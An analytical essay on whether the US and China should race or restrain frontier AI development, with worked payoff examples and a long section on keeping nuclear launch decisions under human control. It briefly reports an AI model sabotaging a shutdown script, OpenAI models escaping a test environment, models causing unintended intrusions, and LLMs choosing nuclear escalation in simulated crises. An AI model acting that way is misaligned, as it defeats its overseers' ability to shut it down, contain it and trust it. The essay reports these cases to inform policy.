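A small example with illustrative numbers shows what the conditions might be. Each of two countries either races, building more capable models as fast as it can, or restrains itself until it can test and control what it has. Without a catastrophe, each gets 3 points if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A catastrophe takes 20 points from each country, whoever caused it. Its probability is p if one country races, q if both do, and zero if neither does.

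On average, then, a lone racer gets 4 − 20p, its restrained rival gets 1 − 20p, and two racers get 2 − 20q each.

| Assumed risk | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, q = 3% | 3 | 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 | Always race |
| p = 6%, q = 9% | 3 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | Match the rival |
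| p = 6%, q = 12% | 3 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 | Always restrain |

With the lowest risks, a country does better to race whether its rival restrains itself (3.6 to 3) or races (1.4 to 0.6). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1.4 each, though they would get 3 each if both restrained themselves. If the risk is 6% when one country races and 9% when both do, a country does better to restrain itself if its rival does (3 to 2.8) and to race if its rival races (0.2 to −0.2), as in a stag hunt. If q, the risk when both race, rises to 12%, a country does better to restrain itself whatever its rival does (3 to 2.8 and −0.2 to −0.4).

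If the rival restrains itself, restraint is the better choice when 3 > 4 − 20p, which means that p, the risk from one racer, must exceed 5%. If the rival races, restraint is better when 1 − 20p > 2 − 20q, which means that a second racer must add more than 5 percentage points to the risk, raising it from p to q.

Much of the dispute about the AI race is therefore about p and q. People who agree on everything else can recommend opposite policies because one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 6%, and nobody can measure it well enough to say who is right. Well-known estimates don't help much. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. That is well above the threshold, but it covers the risk from AI in general, and this argument depends on how much of that risk restraint would remove.

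The value of p needed for restraint also depends on the payoffs. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200 instead of 20, a p of just over 0.5% is enough to make restraint the better reply to restraint. If a lone racer gets 10 instead of 4 because it expects to dominate the world, p has to exceed 35%. An earlier RAND report also treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Since the choice depends on perceptions, the two governments may not think they are playing the same game. If Washington believes the risks are 2% and 3% while Beijing believes they are 6% and 12%, Washington races while Beijing holds back and falls behind.

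Beliefs about the rival matter most in the stag hunt. At 6% and 9%, a country that restrains itself gains 0.2 if its rival does the same and loses 0.4 if its rival doesn't, so restraint is the better choice only if the country is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will restrain itself too. Wagman (2026) makes the same point without numbers in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, where restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman's proposed pact would supply that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, without requiring trust.

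Even a prisoner's dilemma leaves some room for cooperation if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the countries choose again every year, and each will answer a breach by racing from then on. With the lowest risks in the table, a country that cheats gets 3.6 once and 1.4 in every later year, compared with 3 every year for keeping the deal. Cheating is the better choice only for a government that gives next year's payoffs less than about 27% of the weight it gives this year's. A similar incentive probably helped Cold War arms control last. It may work less well for AI, because a single undetected breach could give one country a lead that the other never closes.

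The catastrophe could also be a war, rather than an AI that escapes human control. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if rivals see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if the system they fear is technically impossible. They suggest Washington could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. So an official who thinks the talk of runaway AI is exaggerated still has to include the risk of war in p and q.

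### The Sanders panel and its critics

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, hosted a discussion of these arguments at the US Capitol on April 29, 2026, with Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Two Chinese experts took part from China. Xue Lan runs an institute on international AI governance at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to Common Dreams, Sanders called for dialogue, common safety standards, and progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described this as a break with both parties.

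Xue told the panel that the story of a US-China race was inaccurate and that companies everywhere were competing to build the best safe and reliable model. Few officials in either capital would agree. But Xue also accepted that the rivalry was real and asked for "safe zones" within it, a proposal that doesn't depend on denying the race. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. In the worked example, this is the assumption that each country loses 20 in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it.

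Zeng said scientists have no evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and agreed with Sanders that it could escape human control. So at least some prominent Chinese experts think the risk is high. But this is only weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks, and he would decide whether China restrained itself.

The Washington Post responded with an editorial titled "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous," which noted that the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the United Nations. Fox News reported that Sanders was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials." The commentator Jack Butler compared the senator to Henry Wallace, the former vice president who opposed confronting the Soviet Union in 1948. Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* quotes a column in which Butler wrote that the scariest future for AI would be one shaped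 by a totalitarian adversary.

Before the event began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI," Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported. Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard."

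About two weeks later, Bessent was in Beijing, where American and Chinese delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models. He said there that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to talk, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to an article posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). In both statements, he is willing to cooperate while America leads, and he worries more about losing that lead than about the technology itself.

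Sanders has since moved further from the administration. Before the Beijing summit, he asked Trump and Xi to let leading scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A permanent ban is much harder to defend with the stag hunt than a slowdown is, because both countries would give up whatever good a controllable superintelligence could do.

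### The case for keeping the lead

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes a fuller case against restraint than the panel's critics did. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They first argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that AI increases each country's power to impose its own. In the example's terms, Dodge and Hochberg would put a much higher value on racing alone and a much lower one on being left behind.

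A lead can also help a country write the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that powerful countries tend to set safety standards, and that China would not reciprocate an American slowdown. The point about standards has some force, since a country without frontier companies has little to offer in a negotiation about frontier models. That is a reason to have a lead when talks begin, but it doesn't show that the lead must keep growing.

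Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. AI makes the problem worse, because the same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign or a protein design "with no inspectable change in inventory."

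The Soviet record is mixed evidence. Moscow broke the 1972 treaty on missile defence by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it in 1983, early enough for the United States to respond. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. This suggests limiting an AI agreement to things that the parties can observe, though it doesn't show how many such things there are. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing hours, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings." Yet they propose denying China chips, manufacturing tools and remote access to computing, and they concede that much gets past current controls. A government able to track chips well enough to keep them from China could probably also track many of them for a treaty.

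Talks could themselves help a rival. Dodge and Hochberg think that China, because it trails in models and hardware, wants rules that slow everyone else while it catches up. They add that under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, expertise shared for peaceful purposes sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes the worry about leaks seriously but still recommends that the United States and China discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave before its release. It says neither country should reveal specialised knowledge in areas such as biology or the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data. American developers would help officials decide what to withhold.

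People close to the Chinese state have almost the opposite fear. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Which side a deal would favor depends largely on its type. A fixed ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up, while equal percentage cuts in the pace of progress preserve the leader's advantage. Thorbecke's more modest goal is for each side to know enough about the other's fears and precautions that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for reckless acceleration. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues that the United States has a security interest in working with China on safety even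 if it doesn't trust China, share frontier models or slow down.

Finally, the danger may be smaller than advocates of restraint believe. Trump called the warnings exaggerated, and if p and q are both close to zero, he is right to race. In the intrusions of 2026, models caused harm that their developers had neither intended nor predicted, which is a reason not to be complacent. But we can't use the intrusions to estimate the chance of a disaster with a loss of 20, since none of them came close to that scale.

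Dodge and Hochberg can't easily use this defence. They cite tests from May 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. They write that AI weapons are developing "a mind of their own," and then recommend going as quickly as possible. Someone who believes the first claim should put p and q fairly high, and Dodge and Hochberg never explain why speed would still be safer.

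Both camps should be concerned that the game treats each country as one player with two options, which leaves out the race among American companies. Thorbecke suspects that the strongest pressure on Silicon Valley comes from within it, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* says the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. It is also unclear what winning would mean. A 2026 essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that AI has no finish line comparable to planting a flag on the Moon in the space race. If a lead has to be won again every few months, the payoff of 4 for racing alone may be too high.

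### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models are fairly similar. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. China's Moonshot AI had claimed in July that its Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best American models (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*), but these later estimates suggest that China had not closed the gap.

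The difference in compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is much larger. Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of export controls.

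In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI bought satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia and counted the cooling units on and around its buildings. They used the size and type of the units to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, with room for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them appeared to be running. The researchers then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

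Researchers estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect it to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

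Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the true figure could easily be half or nearly double the estimate. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The 7% compares two sites, so it is better evidence of who can concentrate chips on one enormous project than of national totals.

Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with much less compute partly because they can learn from American models. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, a technique called distillation. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese companies. If following is that much easier than leading, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because its developers would have less to copy.

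A wide gap between rivals can make restraint easier or harder, and Parrack argues that it makes restraint easier. Parrack sees compute as the main American advantage, because more compute means more AI researchers, more experiments in parallel and more AI workers across the economy. The United States could keep that advantage, Parrack argues, while slowing its most dangerous research. Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its compute when American companies can't, export controls might break down during the slowdown, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. A breakdown of export controls seems the most serious, since the argument depends on chips staying scarce in China.

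A country that is far ahead may see no reason to bargain, and a country that is far behind may refuse a deal that makes its position permanent. Salib (2026) says in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An earlier essay in Lawfare argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both countries would then get transformative AI at around the same time and neither could dominate the other.

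In the example, suppose a wide lead raises the United States' payoff when both countries race from 2 to 3, because it expects to win. With p at 6% and q at 12%, racing is now worth 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 to the United States if China races, and restraint is still worth −0.2, so the United States races. But a wide lead should also protect the United States if it holds back while China races. If that protection raises its payoff from 1 to 2, restraint is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, slightly more than racing. The right policy therefore depends on both the size of the lead and how quickly China could close it while the United States held back.

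### A joint laboratory

A more radical idea is to remove the reward for winning the race. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed that the two governments merge two of their best AI companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory that would build the most capable models in the world. Both countries would use the results, so neither would need to race or fear that the other was about to pull ahead. The laboratory could also spend more on safety because no serious competitor would be close behind.

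They chose sharing AI over disarmament because AI has so many uses besides war. A government that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but giving up frontier AI also means losing new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the leader could let its rival catch up at once by sharing a model. But if the two countries only promised to share, either could secretly build something better and hand over an inferior version. A joint laboratory is meant to solve this by building better AI than either country could build in secret.

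To stay that far ahead, it would need the best researchers and most of both governments' AI investment. It would adapt one base model into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also have to split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a shared model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

In the example, this would shrink the gap between the 4 for racing alone and the 1 for being left behind. The logic is sound, but the United States would have to give up its largest advantage. An equal division of compute would end a lead of seven or nine to one, and Washington now restricts the sale to China of the chips it would have to share. The laboratory would also give both countries' armed forces any cyberwarfare capabilities its models had. If it ever fell behind a secret national project, the race would resume after the two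 countries had shared most of what they knew.

In his October 2026 article, Salib takes a harder line and now wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal on pacing. That is closer to how Washington already bargains, although Yuyuan Tantian warned its readers to expect just such a threat to hold China back.

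## Keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control

In a one-sentence agreement reached in Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary contained the same point.

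Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, did not think either country was about to give AI control of its missiles. He called the sentence "a good place to start" for two nuclear powers that also lead in AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). It still took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and Sullivan later explained in his article for Asialink that talks with Washington on the subject would reveal a difference between Moscow and Beijing. Agreeing to the sentence therefore had a diplomatic downside for China.

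The statement creates no legal duty. Each government published its own summary, nobody checks compliance, and a breach has no agreed consequence. Two key terms are also ambiguous. "Human control" could mean that a president weighs the evidence and chooses, or that a president approves whatever a computer recommends. "The decision" could mean the final order alone or everything that leads up to it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, treats the statement as part of a consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Execution comes after the decision, so that consensus covers more than Biden and Xi promised.

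Whether the two governments have reaffirmed the statement is open to interpretation. More detailed talks on it seemed possible before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be on the agenda*. The September summit in Washington led to an incident channel for AI and a promise of faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

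Bessent's version covers conventional war as well as nuclear war, but it requires only that a human be involved in the decision, which is weaker than human control. Navies already break this promise if it is taken literally, because the close-range guns on many warships can fire at incoming missiles without a separate human order for each target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. A nuclear launch is a major military action, so the Shenzhen understanding implies at least some of the 2024 statement. But Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and an American minister's television interview is weaker evidence than a sentence that both governments put in writing.

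Britain and France have gone further than China. In 2022 they and the United States jointly promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision about using nuclear weapons. Because this includes informing the decision, the promise also covers warning and intelligence. Britain has also said that humans will keep political control of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI in its strategic systems.

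Russia has made no comparable public promise. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, designed to allow retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Perimeter reportedly monitors for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with commanders, then passes launch authority to officers in a bunker. It is probably the most automated system in any nuclear arsenal, but it still seems to leave the last step to people.

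### Where AI can enter the nuclear chain

A leader's decision comes near the end of a sequence, and AI can enter at every step.

1. Sensing. Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. Software can pick faint signals out of the noise.
2. Warning. Officers judge whether a signal is an attack. Software can classify it and attach a probability.
3. Analysis. Staff compare the warning with other intelligence, such as troop movements and intercepted messages. A language model can summarise thousands of reports in seconds, and may leave out the one that doesn't fit.
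4. Advice. Commanders present options to the leader. Software can draft them, rank them and estimate the casualties.
5. Decision. The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons or declines to. In the United States the president alone has this authority.
6. Transmission. The order travels to the crews, who check that it is genuine before they launch. Software can reroute messages around damaged networks and help to authenticate them.

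A rule that covers only the decision would allow a government to automate everything else. A president who sees a screen reading "attack confirmed, 98%" above three options still makes the decision, but the information and the options have been determined by software. Having a human "in the loop" used to mean that people also had to "verify and analyze the information" from the warning systems and deal with technical faults, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, asked how to manage the AI risks that such a rule leaves in place.

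The best-known false alarm of the Cold War shows why the earlier steps matter. In 1983 the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and treated the alert as a malfunction. He had no authority to launch missiles, but he may have prevented a disaster at the warning step, which the 2024 statement doesn't clearly cover.

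The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, thinks Petrov was lucky to have one alarm to weigh and the time to doubt it. It argues that an officer using a modern AI system might face dozens of simultaneous alerts, each marked as high confidence. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because in most accounts the satellites reported one missile and then four more. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. That reasoning depends on knowing what an attack should look like, and an officer who mainly supervises software may get little practice in making such judgments.

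None of this justifies keeping AI out of the whole chain. CNAS (2024), an American defence think tank, argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and by helping a country's forces survive a first strike. Leaders are less anxious to fire early when their forces can survive an attack. CNAS also warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues for using AI in planning and predictive maintenance. Software that predicts when a pump in a missile silo will fail has little influence on whether a president believes an attack has begun, so it would be a mistake to regulate it like software that interprets radar.

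AI can also make nuclear war more likely without having any role in launch decisions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) considers nuclear command alongside two other sources of risk, AI-enabled conventional weapons and threats to a country's ability to strike back after an attack. If better software made it possible to find missile submarines, the country that owned them might fear losing its deterrent and put its other nuclear weapons on higher alert, even if humans still made every launch decision.

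### A false warning, minute by minute

Software can reduce the time a leader has to decide, as this example shows. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. The other times in the example are illustrative.

At minute 1, a satellite registers sunlight on high clouds as a large missile launch, much as Soviet satellites did in 1983. Ground radars can't show that the warning is false until minute 12, when real missiles would come within range. A leader who wants to fire before the warheads are due to land must give the order by minute 22, because the crews need the remaining 8 minutes to receive and authenticate it and launch. Part of the military's communications network has also failed that morning for an unrelated reason.

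Without AI, officers treat the two events as unrelated. They look for faults in the satellite data and bring the leader into the call at minute 8. With AI, a program links the two events at minute 2 and reports a coordinated attack. It predicts that a cyberattack will cut the leader off from the missile forces after minute 11. The officers find this alarming and plausible, and the leader joins the call at minute 5.

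| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Leader joins the call | Minute 8 | Minute 5 |
| Latest time for an order | Minute 22 | Minute 11 |
| Time left to decide | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Radars find nothing | Minute 12, ten minutes before the deadline | Minute 12, one minute after the deadline |

The program gets the leader into the call three minutes sooner but makes the deadline eleven minutes earlier, leaving eight fewer minutes to decide. The new deadline also falls just before the radar result that would expose the error. A human still makes the decision, so nothing in this sequence breaches the 2024 statement.

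A check similar to the radar check has worked in practice. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning centre, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. A program that merges all sensor data into one assessment could make this comparison harder, unless officers can still see each sensor's data separately.

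In the example, better software could equally have recognised the sunlight and ended the alarm at minute 2. Its designers have to decide whether to guard more against false alarms or against missing a real attack, and military officials may be reluctant to buy a system that is slow to report one. The time the software saves helps only if people use it to check the warning.

The underlying reason leaders must decide so quickly is the plan to fire before incoming warheads land. A leader willing to absorb a strike and retaliate from submarines does not have to decide by minute 22. This is the reasoning behind de-alerting, which means lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that a launch takes longer. Defenders of high readiness answer that an enemy might destroy missiles in silos before they could be fired, and that two countries racing to restore their readiness in a crisis could frighten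 each other into war. The argument about silos has some merit, but it is weaker for a country that also keeps missiles at sea.

### What simulated crises have shown

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

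In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a fixed deadline.

The deadline result is perhaps the most useful, because real crises have deadlines too. But the deadline in the game was a final turn, after which a losing player could no longer recover, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to having six minutes instead of fourteen. Twenty-one games among three models are also too few to support precise percentages, and the companies have since released stronger models.

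Simulations of this kind can't measure how likely a nuclear war is. The designer chooses the scenario, the available actions and what counts as winning, and a different set of actions could produce a very different rate of nuclear use. A model may well treat the simulation as a game with no real consequences, as the newer Claude models may have done in Anthropic's replays of its cybersecurity incidents. War games with human players have the same problem, because the players also know that nobody will die.

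No government has announced a plan to let a chatbot choose whether to launch, so experiments on people who receive advice from AI are more relevant. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with a suggestion from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, and those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this bias levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short course could make an officer worse at supervising AI. But the participants were ordinary adults doing a task without serious consequences, while warning officers train for years. A better test would give these officers realistic false alarms with and without AI assistance. Armed forces could run it, though they would probably keep the results secret.

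### The Chicago and Rome declarations

In July 2025, eighty years after the first nuclear test, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago and issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. AI was one of several concerns. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the laureates called on all states to have more "cooperative dialogue" about AI's scientific, legal and military implications. The declaration also made fairly specific proposals for keeping humans in control and preserving leaders' time to decide.

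AI had become a central topic by the second assembly, a year later. More than 200 people attended the meeting, held from July 14 to 16, 2026, in Rome and at the Pope's summer residence in Castel Gandolfo. They included laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, nuclear experts from more than 30 institutions, religious leaders, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The assembly followed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls for a global effort to regulate AI. Tong Zhao, Tatsujiro Suzuki, Manpreet Sethi and Melissa Parke took part as members of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN).

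The result was the Rome Declaration, also circulated as "Humanity at the Threshold." Its main demand is a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command, control and launch nuclear weapons. The participants also want longer decision times, better crisis communications, an end to the expansion of nuclear arsenals and new arms control talks. They ask each nuclear-armed state to conduct a fail-safe review of whether AI could take control of its nuclear forces or manipulate them. They also want to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement of AI unless people can monitor and halt it.

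The Rome declaration therefore went beyond the Chicago one by calling for a binding agreement and connecting the nuclear arms race with the race to build frontier AI. It also involved people from the companies in the AI race. But both declarations are appeals by individuals and do not bind any government. "Reckless" would be a particularly weak treaty term, because no state would describe its own use of AI that way. A treaty would have to list what it prohibits, such as software that can transmit a launch order without a human command.

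Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, welcomed the declaration but argued that its value depends on whether governments and companies turn its principles into practical safeguards. In the network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), he says human control requires at least that decision-makers know which assessments come from AI, can challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to ignore those assessments. In the worked example, the leader had the authority to do this but too little time.

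Gryazin suggests that governments begin without waiting for a treaty, by telling each other their national rules for human control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. The Vienna Document, under which states exchange military information and announce major military activities in advance, is a European precedent. Gryazin also wants the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to discuss how their warning systems handle AI-generated assessments.

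These confidence-building measures are attractive mainly because governments could adopt them soon, but they are easy to fake. A state can describe a policy of human control while its engineers build something else, and notice of an exercise reveals little about the software in a command bunker. The measures would do more to prevent misunderstandings between governments that want to avoid war than to restrain one that intends to cheat. That is still worthwhile, because accidental nuclear war is mostly a problem of misunderstanding.

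Gryazin also cites the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July. The breach, Gryazin argues, shows that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are insufficient, and that AI tools near nuclear command systems need several independent barriers around them. Gryazin accepts that it doesn't show a language model could enter such a system.

### Proposals from American and Chinese researchers

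In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made more specific proposals. Both belong to a track two dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese perspective on what the two countries could agree to. Sisson and Jiang are concerned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyberattack, leaving the other government minutes to work out whether anyone had ordered it.

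According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, Sisson proposes that in both countries, only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This would extend human control from the use of nuclear weapons to attacks that could cut off information or communications for the people responsible for them. But a human could still order such an attack, which the victim would find at least as frightening as an accident, so the rule addresses only part of the danger.

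Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and protections around energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control," because otherwise both countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The shared definition is probably the most valuable of the proposals and the easiest to begin, since diplomats can write it without revealing how any weapon works. A useful definition would specify what the human must see, how long the human must have to decide, and which steps software may never take alone.

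Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The first country could use the hotline to explain that the response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

But a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. An honest government's message would be more believable if it came with help, such as the technical details needed to stop the operation. A hotline also works only if the government responsible knows what its system is doing, and Anthropic learned of most of its models' intrusions only afterwards. The other government must also answer the call, and China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February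 2023.

The proposals come from two scholars and do not bind either government. Their dialogue helps inform official discussions, and the promise on crisis communications made at the September summit is consistent with their proposals. But an agreement to stay in contact would be easier for both armed forces to accept than a ban on automated attacks. China's state security minister wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and the United States used it extensively in the war with Iran.

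### Arms control after New START

Governments might once have tried to add AI rules to existing nuclear treaties. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and provided for regular data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. Technical officials from both countries could settle disputes through a standing commission.

When New START expired in 2026, the United States and Russia lost a legal framework that they could have revived and extended. The treaty contained no rules on AI, and it did not cover warning systems or apply to China. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked the two countries to keep to the treaty's main limits, exchange data as a sign of good faith and start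 negotiating at once. It described an "almost complete absence" of communication on strategic stability among nuclear adversaries in 2025. Without talks, diplomats have little chance of agreeing on a clause about AI.

The loss of information may also increase the influence of AI. Without declarations and inspections, each government has to estimate the other's forces from satellite images and intercepted messages, work that analysts increasingly give to software. An error in that software would be harder to catch without inspectors to count the missiles.

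However, a future treaty could not simply copy New START's methods. Sullivan notes that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, while it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything one can do. An inspector could confirm that a launch control room has two officers and two keys, but could not easily find out how much of the officers' information came from a model. No nuclear power would let a rival examine the code of its command system. Inspections might cover the physical launch controls, but they would reveal much less about warning and analysis, where the danger in the worked example arose.

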